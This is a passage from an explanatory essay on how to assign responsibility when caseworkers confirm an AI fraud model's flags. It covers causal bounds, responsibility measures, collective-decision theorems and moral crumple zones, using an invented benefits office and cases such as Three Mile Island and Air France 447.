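Nobody can observe what this caseworker would have decided with the flag hidden, but the office's rates limit the possibilities. The invented caseworkers suspend 75% of wrongly flagged claims when they see the flag, and would suspend 40% of such claims unaided. (These are the 25% and 60% catch rates from the office's comparison of normal and unaided review.) *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how to use such rates to put limits on the "probability of necessity", which here is the probability that the claimant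 would have kept the payment if the flag had been hidden, given that the caseworker saw it and suspended the claim.

Imagine 100 honest claims that the model has wrongly flagged. Each would have one outcome with the flag shown and one with it hidden, which makes four groups. Let *c* be the number of claims that the flag *saves*, perhaps because a red warning prompts the caseworker to open the payslip. The two rates then fix the size of every group:

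| Flag shown | Flag hidden | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Suspension | 40 − *c* |
| Suspension | No suspension | 35 + *c* |
| No suspension | Suspension | *c* |
| No suspension | No suspension | 25 − *c* |

The first two rows add up to 75, and the first and third to 40, as they should. Of the 75 claimants who lose their payment with the flag shown, 35 + *c* lose it because of the flag. No group can be smaller than zero, so *c* lies between 0 and 25. The probability that showing the flag made the difference is therefore at least 35/75, or 47%, and at most 60/75, or 80%. In general, if *p* is the rate of harm with the flag shown and *q* the lower rate with it hidden:

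(*p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*

The lower bound is exact if *c* is 0, meaning that showing the flag never saves a claim. Tian and Pearl call this assumption "no prevention". It is often plausible for a poison, but less so for a warning, which may make some people look harder. If the assumption fails, the probability is higher than 47%. If the flag saves just 3 claims in 100, the probability rises above one half, to 38/75, or 51%.

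The civil standard of proof is a probability above 50%, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the rate of harm. A rate that more than doubles guarantees a probability above 50% that the exposure made the difference, provided the comparison is fair. In the benefits office the rate rises by a factor of only 1.9, but that doesn't show that the flag probably made no difference, since the probability that it did could still be as high as 80%.

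The most important assumption here is that the claims with the flag hidden were chosen at random, as in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). An office can use this design even where the law requires a person to make the final decision. If caseworkers had more time for the claims with the flag hidden, the bounds describe the combined effect of the flag and the time difference.

The investigator must also have no evidence that sets this claim apart from the other wrongly flagged ones. If they have such evidence, they should use rates for similar claims, such as those with an earnings record more than a year old. They can choose similar claims by any feature that was fixed before the flag appeared, but not by a later one, such as how long the review took. The flag may have shortened the review, so comparing only short reviews would undo the benefit of random assignment.

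Finally, the rates are estimates, so the range of 47% to 80% is less precise than it looks. If the 40% comes from 100 wrong flags in the unaided set, its margin of error alone means that the lower bound could be anywhere from 33% to 59%.

Other data can narrow the range, sometimes by a lot. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of a patient who had taken a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug was probably not to blame. In a second study, 2,000 patients choose for themselves whether to take it. Of the 1,000 who take the drug, 2 die, and of the 1,000 who decline it, 28 die. The trial implies that about 28 of these 2,000 patients would die without the drug. That matches the 28 deaths among those who declined it, so the two who took it and died would have survived without it. Tian and Pearl acknowledge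 that the numbers are contrived, but the benefits office could try something similar by also recording what happens when caseworkers choose for themselves whether to see the flag. Knowing part of the causal structure can also narrow the range, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

### Sorting errors by what a person alone would have done

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also compare a joint decision with what a person would have decided alone, but they use the comparison to assign responsibility directly. They object that Shapley shares can give the most blame to whoever contributes most to a task. In their arrangement, the AI system decides alone when it is confident and asks a person when it is unsure. They call the cases sent to a person "flagged", but "referred" is clearer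 here because a flag in the benefits office is an accusation of fraud.

They tested the scheme on chest X-rays, from a set of 5,863 images labelled as pneumonia or normal:

| Type of error | Would a person alone have made it? | Who is responsible | Errors in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, referred | Yes | The person who decided | 2 |
| Inevitable, not referred | Yes | The AI system and whoever designed the referral mechanism | 83 |
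| Avoidable | No | The AI system and whoever designed the referral mechanism | 73 |

The simulation used a small neural network as the AI system and a stronger image classifier, ResNet-18, in place of a doctor. It therefore shows how the scheme works, but not how responsibility for diagnostic errors would be divided in a hospital.

The person is responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors, largely because the small network so rarely asked for help. If the designer had made it refer every image, the doctor would have been responsible for all 85 inevitable errors, although those patients would have received the same wrong diagnoses. Qi and colleagues admit that it may seem odd to hold the AI system responsible for the 83 errors that a referral would not have prevented, but they argue that a responsible system should always consider asking for help. This is a standard for how the machine should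 behave, much like the "careful reviewer" standard for the person.

The scheme has difficulty with cases where the AI system's output misleads the reviewer. Suppose the system is unsure about an X-ray and refers it to a doctor with a wrong suggestion. The doctor would have been right alone but follows the suggestion. The scheme defines this error as avoidable, so it assigns responsibility to the AI system and the designer. That seems at least partly right, but the justification is that the system failed to refer the case, and here it did refer it. In the paper's conclusion, Qi and colleagues instead divide avoidable errors by whether the system referred the case, and say that the human may be responsible for some of them. On that version, the misled doctor could be held responsible. The simulation couldn't have exposed this problem, because ResNet-18 classifies each image independently and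 the small network's suggestion could not affect its answer.

An office also can't sort its own errors this way, because it doesn't know what each caseworker would have decided alone. The bounds imply only that between 140 and 240 of the invented office's 300 wrongful suspensions were avoidable in Qi and colleagues' sense.

An earlier framework, from *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), represents a misled reviewer more directly. The paper considers an AI system that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the system suggests treatment C and the patient does badly. Suggesting treatment E might have helped because E is better for the patient, or because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. To isolate the clinician's part, the paper keeps C as the system's action but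 has the clinician respond as though the system had suggested E.

For the benefits office, this means leaving the flag in the software, so that confirming it would still suspend the payment, but having the caseworker judge the claim as if there were no flag. If the caseworker would then have cleared the claimant, the flag caused the harm by influencing their judgement. Hiding the flag at random measures this effect across many claims.

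Interactions are harder to analyse when decisions follow one another. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines a simulated patient whose treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI system at step 10, treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. But 45.6% of the override's effect would have come through what the clinician and the system did afterwards, and the rest through the patient's condition. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide that 45.6% between the clinician and the system. A missed override can therefore look decisive partly because of how others would have responded if it had happened. Both papers on sepsis need a complete model of how each party responds, along with an assumption about the role of chance that the data alone cannot confirm. An investigator may be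 able to get such a model of the software, but is unlikely to get one of the caseworker.

### Arrangements that leave several parties responsible, or none

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how a decision process is structured instead of a particular harm. In these papers, a party is responsible if at some point it could have *guaranteed* that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did. This is stricter than the two-by-two test, which holds the other party's actual behaviour fixed. "Diffusion" means that more than one party is responsible for the same outcome, and a "gap" means that no single party is. Gaps here result from how the process divides power, whereas Matthias was concerned with gaps caused by unpredictable machines.

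In the benefits office, a wrongful suspension requires both a flag from the model and a confirmation from the reviewer. If the model counts as a party, each could have prevented the harm, so responsibility is diffuse. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when two parties act in turn and each knows what has gone before, they can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a "dictator", who can bring about any of the possible outcomes alone. With more than two parties, any process that avoids diffusion must at some point leave the whole decision to one of them.

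The office could satisfy the theorem by letting caseworkers suspend or pay any claim, whatever the model's output. They would then be the only responsible parties. But the flag could still mislead them, and the theorem covers only formal power, not influence. A manager who did this to make accountability clear might create a moral crumple zone, in which caseworkers take the blame for errors the model led them to make.

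Responsibility gaps can arise when several people must agree to prevent a harm. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use the example of US states where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible in the sense of having been able to guarantee clemency. The governor might have refused even if the board had agreed, and the governor could not overrule the board. Most people would still blame the board, and Jiang and Naumov acknowledge a different kind of responsibility for a party whose action makes the harm certain.

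A benefits office can create the same gap by requiring both a caseworker and a supervisor to approve the return of a suspended payment. If it instead requires two people to suspend a payment and lets either of them restore it, both are responsible whenever a wrongful suspension goes ahead. Anyone can check for gaps by hand in an office this small, but Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for them is computationally hard in general, even when every party acts only once and in a fixed order.

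These results change when people lack information. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao describe Alice holding a long and a short straw and Bob choosing one. Bob could have picked the other straw, but he could not tell which was which, so it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the result. They therefore hold a person responsible only if that person also knew how to prevent the outcome.

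How this applies to the caseworker depends on what counts as harm. If only wrongful suspensions count, the caseworker always knows that rejecting every flag would prevent them. If paying fraudulent claims also counts, a caseworker who cannot tell an honest claim from a fraudulent one is in Bob's position. The second definition is fairer to someone whose job is to get both kinds of decision right.

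In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) set four conditions for assigning responsibility to individual parties in groups of people and AI agents: each party must have contributed causally, nobody's responsibility may exceed what they could foresee, at least one party must have a substantial share, and the shares must account for all of the responsibility. They prove that no method can meet all four conditions when the group contains a feedback loop between people and AI agents and the agents' autonomy exceeds a threshold. More oversight or better audits would not help if the level of autonomy stayed the same.

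The theorem holds within their mathematical model, and their 3,000 test cases were synthetic. It probably doesn't apply to the benefits office, where the model acts once, a person approves or rejects its output, and the process ends. An office whose agents act mostly without approval, and whose staff and agents keep responding to each other, would be closer to the situation the theorem describes. Even there, someone could reasonably drop the fourth condition. Mu and Najib assign 0.12 of the responsibility for the snowy crash to nobody, which seems more honest than assigning it to someone arbitrarily.

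The later *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) reverses the argument about diffusion by treating shared responsibility as something to aim for. An arrangement has "*k*-oversight" if at least *k* parties are responsible for every possible harm. In one example, there are three lakes and six factories. Each factory has to dump waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories choose it. If one AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either agent can keep all the fish alive by spreading its own waste evenly. Both are therefore responsible for any deaths, and one faulty agent cannot kill the fish unless the other also fails. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* parties can too, and they give an efficient method for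 finding such a division.

For an organisation that mainly wants to prevent harm, this is a better goal than having a single person to blame, but it guarantees only that each party can prevent the harm. The benefits office already has two-oversight of wrongful suspensions if the model counts as a party, yet its caseworkers still confirm three in four wrong flags.

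## Judging whether the reviewer's decision was reasonable

In the invented benefits case, the counterfactual test showed that a careful caseworker would have prevented the suspension. This caseworker may still have decided reasonably, because a sensible decision can turn out wrong. The investigator has to judge whether confirming the flag was a good choice given what the caseworker knew at 10:42.

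### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

People rate a decision differently when they know how it turned out. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated a test that Baron and Hershey published in 1988. Participants rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 if the patient lived and 0.88 if he died, even though the operation's stated death rate was lower in the version in which he died (2% instead of 8%).

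*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a sound decision with a bad outcome at an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a container as empty when it still holds milk, and an operator who trusts that alert ruins the milk.

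The factory gets about 3,900 correct alerts for each false one. Operators estimated that they could tell for themselves whether a container was empty 90% of the time. But false alerts are so rare that even when an operator thinks there is still milk inside, the chance of a false alert is only about 0.2%. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while climbing up to look has one of about 748, mostly from delayed production. The best policy is to obey every alert, so an operator who destroys a full container this way has decided well. (Managers at the factory mostly disagreed, though the researchers call the few answers they collected anecdotal.)

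The result depends on how strong the operator's own evidence is. With these costs, looking is worthwhile only if what the operator knows is at least about 580 times as likely with a full container as with an empty one. Someone who had filled the container half an hour earlier might well have evidence that strong, since a container lasts four hours on average. In one of the study's scenarios, the shift supervisor had done that and then left the room. Pressing the button was reasonable for the operator, who didn't know this, but probably wouldn't have been for the supervisor.

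### The average human share over many decisions

In their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer propose three measures for judging a person's part in past decisions. The first, which comes from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), covers many decisions at once. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone knows it:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*)

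A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, *H*(*Z* | *Y*), is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains, on average, for someone who already knows *Y*. If *Z* is the final decision and *Y* is everything the system observed, calculated and recommended, then:

average human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

If the system's output always determines the decision, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0, as it is for the dairy operator under the best policy. If the decision is unrelated to the output, the share is 1.

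Suppose the benefits office handles 100,000 claims. The model flags 10,000 of them, caseworkers confirm 9,850 of the flags, and the office pays the unflagged claims automatically. The uncertainty about whether a claim ends in suspension is 0.464 bits. Knowing which claims were flagged reduces this to 0.011 bits, so the average human share is 2.4%.

An office could easily get this wrong by using only claims from its review queue. Every claim there is flagged, so knowing about the flag removes no uncertainty, and the formula gives a human share of 100%. The measure also doesn't reflect the quality of people's contributions, so caseworkers who rejected flags at random would increase their share.

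### How people's contributions compare with the model

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how closely people's share of responsibility matches the share an ideal decision-maker would have. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a simulated factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller. A red or green light showed an automated system's conclusion about the item. The researchers controlled how well the students could tell the items apart, and had each student work with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly.

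| Student's ability | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap was among low-ability students who had the accurate system. They should have left nearly everything to it, but they overestimated their own ability and contributed much more than the model predicted. They would have done better by just following the light, so a larger human share can be a sign of worse decisions.

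The same gap appeared in a second experiment with 30 students (12% predicted, 43% measured), and *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022) reported it again (12% predicted, 49% measured). The second experiment also included a system set so strongly to avoid missing defects that only about half of its warnings were right. The model predicted that students would rely on this system much less, with a human share of 73%, and the measured share was 85%.

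These students trusted a good system too little, whereas many reviewers in other experiments trusted wrong advice too much. The two findings are compatible, since the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study made both mistakes. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, which caseworkers seldom do.

People's sense of their own contribution followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, students with low ability rated their contribution at 4.3 with the poor system and 2.5 with the accurate one. Douer and Meyer's conclusion that participants judged their contribution quite accurately is too strong, because they rescaled the ratings before comparing them with the measured shares, which can hide a general tendency to claim too much or too little. The ratings also depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on what they had contributed.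 The benefits caseworker who says "I mostly went by the flag" may therefore largely be judging the model.

An office that reviews its caseworkers' decisions in bulk should also find out which kind of mistake they make. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by following a system too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. Counting rejected flags can't reveal the second kind, and urging caseworkers to be more sceptical wouldn't reduce it.

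### The human share of the information behind one decision

An average requires more than one decision, so Douer and Meyer propose two other measures for a single event. One compares three estimates of the same probability, based on the system's output alone, the person's own observation alone, and both together.

In their example, 20% of cases are signals, meaning events that someone should act on. The system raises an alert for 69% of signals and for 7% of other cases. The system has now raised an alert, but the person sees strong evidence that there is no signal.

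- The alert is about 10 times as likely with a signal as without one. It raises the odds of a signal from 1 to 4 to about 10 to 4, a 72% chance.
- The person's observation is about 29 times as likely *without* a signal. Taken alone, it implies a 1% chance.
- Together they imply an 8% chance.

The combined estimate is much closer to the person's than to the system's. To measure this, Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions. It starts from a halfway distribution, *M*, which is the average of the two. It then measures how much information someone would lose by using *M* in place of each original, averages the two losses and takes the square root:

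*D*(*P*, *Q*) = √(½ Σ *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*/*M*))

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if each rules out everything the other allows. In the example it is 0.58 between the combined estimate and the system's, and 0.16 between the combined estimate and the person's. The human share of the information is therefore:

0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16) ≈ 79%

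(The rounded distances give 78%.) Although the system is generally the better detector, the person provided most of the information here because this observation was so clear.

The 79% describes an ideal reasoner who has both pieces of evidence, so it would be the same for a real person who never noticed the alert. It also isn't a share of blame. *When No One Owns the Judgment* similarly argues that records of who contributed what can provide evidence for a decision about accountability but can't settle it.

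### How reasonable the chosen action was

The third measure scores the action itself. In the example, either correct answer is worth 10, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed signal costs 20. (One line of the paper prints the last figure as 20, but the calculation uses −20.) With an 8% chance of a signal, the expected values are:

accept the alert: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

reject the alert: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

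A simple rule would call the action with the higher value reasonable and the other unreasonable, however small the difference. To avoid this, Douer and Meyer use the SoftMax function, which turns expected values into probabilities of choosing each action. They then divide the probability of the chosen action by that of the best one, which simplifies to:

reasonableness = *e*<sup>(value of chosen action − value of best action)</sup>

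Rejecting the alert scores 1 (fully reasonable), and accepting it scores almost 0. In the example there was a signal, so the person rejected a correct alert and lost 20 points. Rejecting it was still the right decision given the evidence, and 8% of such decisions will end this way.

Intermediate scores are rare. In one of the paper's close cases, the SoftMax probabilities are 56% for accepting and 44% for rejecting, which gives rejecting a score of about 78%. But the score depends on the units used for the payoffs. If the payoffs were ten times as large, perhaps because of a change of currency, the score would fall to about 9% even though the decision was the same. The measure reliably identifies the best action, but an investigator shouldn't give much weight to a score of 78% without a good reason for the scale.

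Douer and Meyer suggest applying their measures to the UBS case but don't do the calculation.

### If nobody told the reviewer the error rate

The example assumes that the person knows how often the system is wrong, but they may not have been told. In the table, only the person's beliefs about the system change, while the alert, the observation and the payoffs stay the same.

| Belief about the alert | Chance of a signal | Best action | Score for rejecting |
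|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 1% | Reject | 100% |
| As accurate as it really is | 8% | Reject | 100% |
| Nearly perfect (alerts for 99% of signals and 1% of other cases) | 46% | Accept | 5% |

The same decision can be entirely reasonable or almost indefensible, depending on how reliable the reviewer believed the system was. If the provider's training material described the system as nearly perfect, a reviewer who accepted a false alert may have reasoned well from bad information. The investigator should therefore score the decision under each belief the reviewer could reasonably have held and report the range of scores.

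Reviewers can sometimes learn the error rate from experience. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less after seeing more errors. They could see the errors, but the benefits caseworker never hears about a claim again after the click, and so might learn nothing from thousands of flags about how many are wrong.

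Showing the system's confidence in each case may also help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the AI system's predicted probability recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. They also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The hypothetical caseworker saw a red warning but not the score of 0.83, which was barely above the office's threshold of 0.80.

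### Where the measures can mislead an investigator

The average share requires stable conditions. If the provider updates the model or caseworkers tire during a shift, a figure for the whole year mixes different situations. The office should then calculate the share separately for shorter periods.

The two measures for a single event require knowing what the reviewer saw and believed, and a log records only part of this. Recording the reviewer's judgement before they see the AI's advice doesn't always help, because when the advice agrees with that judgement, nobody can infer whether the reviewer relied on it (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

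The example also assumes that the person and the system use unrelated evidence. In the benefits office, both used the same earnings record. With 96% of flags correct, the odds of fraud are 24 to 1. A caseworker who treats the earnings figure as separate evidence, ten times as likely in a fraudulent claim as in an honest one, would put the odds at 240 to 1. The correct odds are still 24 to 1, because the flag already reflects that figure.

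Choosing the payoffs is a moral judgement as well as a technical one. Douer and Meyer use the payoffs the person associates with each result. Confirming every flag would then count as reasonable for a caseworker who cares mainly about the hourly target. An inquiry should instead use the payoffs the office ought to assign, including the harm to an honest claimant who goes without money.

The most serious problem for the benefits case is that the worked example allows only accepting and rejecting, and scores them on what the person already knew. A caseworker who opens nothing has no evidence against the flag, so confirming it can look reasonable. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin offer a stricter standard, which grades blameworthiness by expected cost and by what each party *could* know. Another solution is to treat looking further as a third action that takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works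 out when this is worthwhile for a reviewer of financial figures. If each lookup takes 3 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours, the reviewer should check every line once the error rate exceeds 4.5%. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, which did check more when told of a higher error rate, but the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

### A checklist without the mathematics

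An investigator can use the same reasoning without calculating entropy or distances. The answers below are for the invented example of the 11-second confirmation, and assume that the office worked out its 4% error rate only afterwards.

| Question | Benefits case |
|---|---|
| What had the reviewer seen, and what else could they have opened? | A red warning and an undated earnings figure; the payslip was available |
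| How often is the system wrong, and did the reviewer know? | 4% of flags; nobody had told them |
| Did the reviewer have evidence that the system lacked? | No; the earnings figure came from the record behind the flag |
| How bad is each mistake, and who can undo it? | An honest claimant goes without money until someone notices; the office may recover a payment made to a fraudster |
| Was there a better option than yes or no? | Yes, opening the payslip |
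| What would that option have cost? | A little time, and about four minutes in total if it led to a rejection |
| Would the answers be the same if the flag had been correct? | They should be; an assessor who doesn't know the outcome can check |

Given what the screen showed, confirming the flag was defensible. If 4% of flags are wrong, confirming is better than rejecting unless a wrongful suspension is more than 24 times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim. If 30% were wrong, that threshold would be only 2.3 times, so a caseworker who had no idea of the error rate could not have been sure that confirming was better.

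Not opening the payslip is much harder to defend. Suppose opening it takes 20 seconds and exposes half of all wrong flags. If 4 of every 100 flags are wrong, checking all 100 would take about 33 minutes and protect two honest claimants, or about 17 minutes each, plus the time to write out the rejections. Even if only 1% of flags were wrong, protecting one claimant would take just over an hour. The case for opening the payslip therefore doesn't depend much on knowing the error rate.

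The caseworker also had time to check for another 20 seconds. This was their 43rd case in just over 42 minutes, so they were on target, and the longer review would have taken 31 seconds, well under the average of 60. But rejecting the flag would have put them three minutes behind, and the screen hid the date that would have given them a reason to check.

Confirming the flag was therefore reasonable given what the caseworker had seen, but deciding to look no further probably wasn't. In the replay, 34 of 40 colleagues also confirmed the flag. Their agreement doesn't make it reasonable to have looked no further, since a whole office can share a bad habit, but it does suggest that the caseworker learned the habit at work.

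## How blame is assigned, and whether the reviewer deserves it

The caseworker in the invented benefits office probably should have opened the payslip, but that doesn't mean they deserve most of the blame for the suspension. How much blame a person deserves depends on how much they controlled and knew, and on how that compares with everyone else involved. People often blame whoever was closest to the harm, and an inquiry can make the same mistake.

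### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this tendency after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After a blockage stopped the flow of water, the plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because workers had left some valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and switched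 off the emergency pumps.

Less than two weeks later, a headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but wrote that without human failures the accident "would have been a minor incident". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects to treating their actions in isolation, because designers had hidden the plant's condition from them, and managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks and encouraged shortcuts in testing valves.

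Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

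American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish argues that aviation rules make such blame likely. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" an aircraft and "the final authority" over its operation, even though software controls most of a modern flight. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

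The benefits office has a similar arrangement. Its rules give the caseworker the final say, but the model flags which claims look suspicious and the screen layout determines what the caseworker sees first. Elish also describes a 2015 Tesla proposal that closely resembles the office's one-click button. Tesla's cars would change lanes by themselves once the driver approved the change by clicking the turn signal.

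### What the cases can and cannot prove

Two famous accidents can show that people sometimes blame operators out of proportion to their control, but not how often this happens. Elish studies how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States. She doesn't claim to add anything about the causes of either accident, and she leaves theories of legal liability aside.

The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information they needed. The Air France pilots, by Elish's account, should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, though their training and the aircraft's design had prepared them badly. "Limited control" describes both cases, so the label alone doesn't show how much blame an operator deserves.

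Elish offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician quickly entered a particular wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error, as though it had not. The press blamed the computer, and Elish suggests three reasons. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the overdose until patients complained of pain. The machine had also failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the automation in her two main cases had worked as designed.

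By these criteria, the benefits caseworker is at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone. The payslip would have exposed the mistake, so people can say the caseworker could have known, and the model may have processed the old record as its designers intended. The caseworker's best protection is that a wrongful suspension usually comes to light through an appeal rather than in the press, which gives the office time to investigate before anyone assigns blame.

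The courts eventually disagreed with the early headlines about Flight 447. In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France, finding some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both of manslaughter, fined each the maximum €225,000 and called them "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal.

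The conviction shows that blame doesn't always stay with the operator, although shifting it took almost 17 years. But an inquiry that blames only the organisation can be as incomplete as one that blames only the person at the controls. Taken as a full explanation of the crash, the word "solely" would leave out the pilots' actions, which Elish herself counts among the causes.

### Three objections

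Elish's complaint seems weaker because professionals take on their duties knowingly. A pilot or doctor accepts the final say along with the training, pay and status, and the public benefits from having one person who must answer for the result. Elish partly agrees, since a machine cannot be held to account in a way that serves justice.

But a reviewer who accepts a duty to check doesn't thereby accept blame for what the check could not reveal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, notes that experts may have wide discretion yet lack the information to use it, because the tool omits or even obscures it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation in a complex case, in a hospital that encourages deference to the system, risks absorbing all of the liability.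 The caseworker accepted a duty to review flags, but nobody told them that 4% of the flags were wrong or showed them the date of the earnings record.

A second objection is that some operators really are negligent, and calling them crumple zones doesn't change that. The Uber operator in Tempe, for example, had a television show playing. The reply is that a negligent operator can still receive a disproportionate share of the blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of military teams that use AI, describes the operator in a moral crumple zone as "potentially blameworthy", but unable to have caused the harm without the technology around them. One of its examples is the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, after which the military punished some personnel while nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that had led to the tragedy. Showing that an operator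 is a crumple zone therefore requires evidence that others with as much control or more received less blame, as well as any excuses the operator had.

The third objection, a practical one, is that caseworkers may check even less if they know that an inquiry will blame the target and the screen. This is plausible, and none of the studies discussed here rules it out. But if blame stops at the caseworker, the managers who chose the target have little reason to change it, and they control the conditions under which every claim is reviewed.

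An office can also enforce care before anyone is harmed, by regularly checking whether caseworkers open the evidence behind a random sample of flags and dealing with those who don't. This treats everyone who skips the check alike. Punishing only the caseworker whose shortcut happened to hurt someone is less fair and probably deters less, since any single shortcut is unlikely to lead to an inquiry.

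### Is anyone responsible?

If the reviewer deserves only part of the blame, the rest may belong to someone else or to nobody. Philosophers disagree about how often it belongs to nobody. *In the loop, out of sync*, a study of how people judge such cases, summarises the debate.

Matthias and the philosopher Robert Sparrow hold that learning machines create responsibility gaps unless people suitably constrain what the machines can do. Sebastian Köhler and colleagues reply that the standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. A manager is negligent if they could have foreseen the kind of error that occurred and took no reasonable steps against it, even if they didn't foresee the particular error.

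The disagreement depends largely on how specific foresight has to be. Nobody in the benefits office could have predicted that the model would flag this claimant on this day, but outdated earnings records were foreseeable, and checking a few hundred flags would have shown how often the model was wrong. So negligence seems to account for responsibility here. A real responsibility gap is more likely if the provider tested thoroughly, the office monitored its results, the reviewer read the file, and the model still failed in a way that none of these checks could have revealed. Such a harm might be an accident, though the claimant would still need the money.

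The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has described the opposite of a responsibility gap, "responsibility abundance", in which several parties may be responsible but it is hard to attribute responsibility clearly to any of them. Abundance resembles Thompson's problem of many hands, and it describes the benefits office better than a gap does. The risk is that each party will blame the others until nobody seems responsible, so abundance can look just like a gap from outside. An investigator can tell the two apart by considering each party separately before comparing them.

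Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that organisations can prevent responsibility gaps by keeping systems under "meaningful human control". They set two conditions. The system must *track* the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive in the situation. It must also be possible to *trace* its behaviour to at least one person who understands what the system can do, where it fails and what effects it is likely to have.

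The benefits model fails the tracking condition because its output did not depend on whether the earnings record was current, which any caseworker would care about. It may also fail the tracing condition, since nobody in the office knew the error rate. Both conditions require more than having a person click a confirm button, and they direct attention to the people who chose and configured the system.

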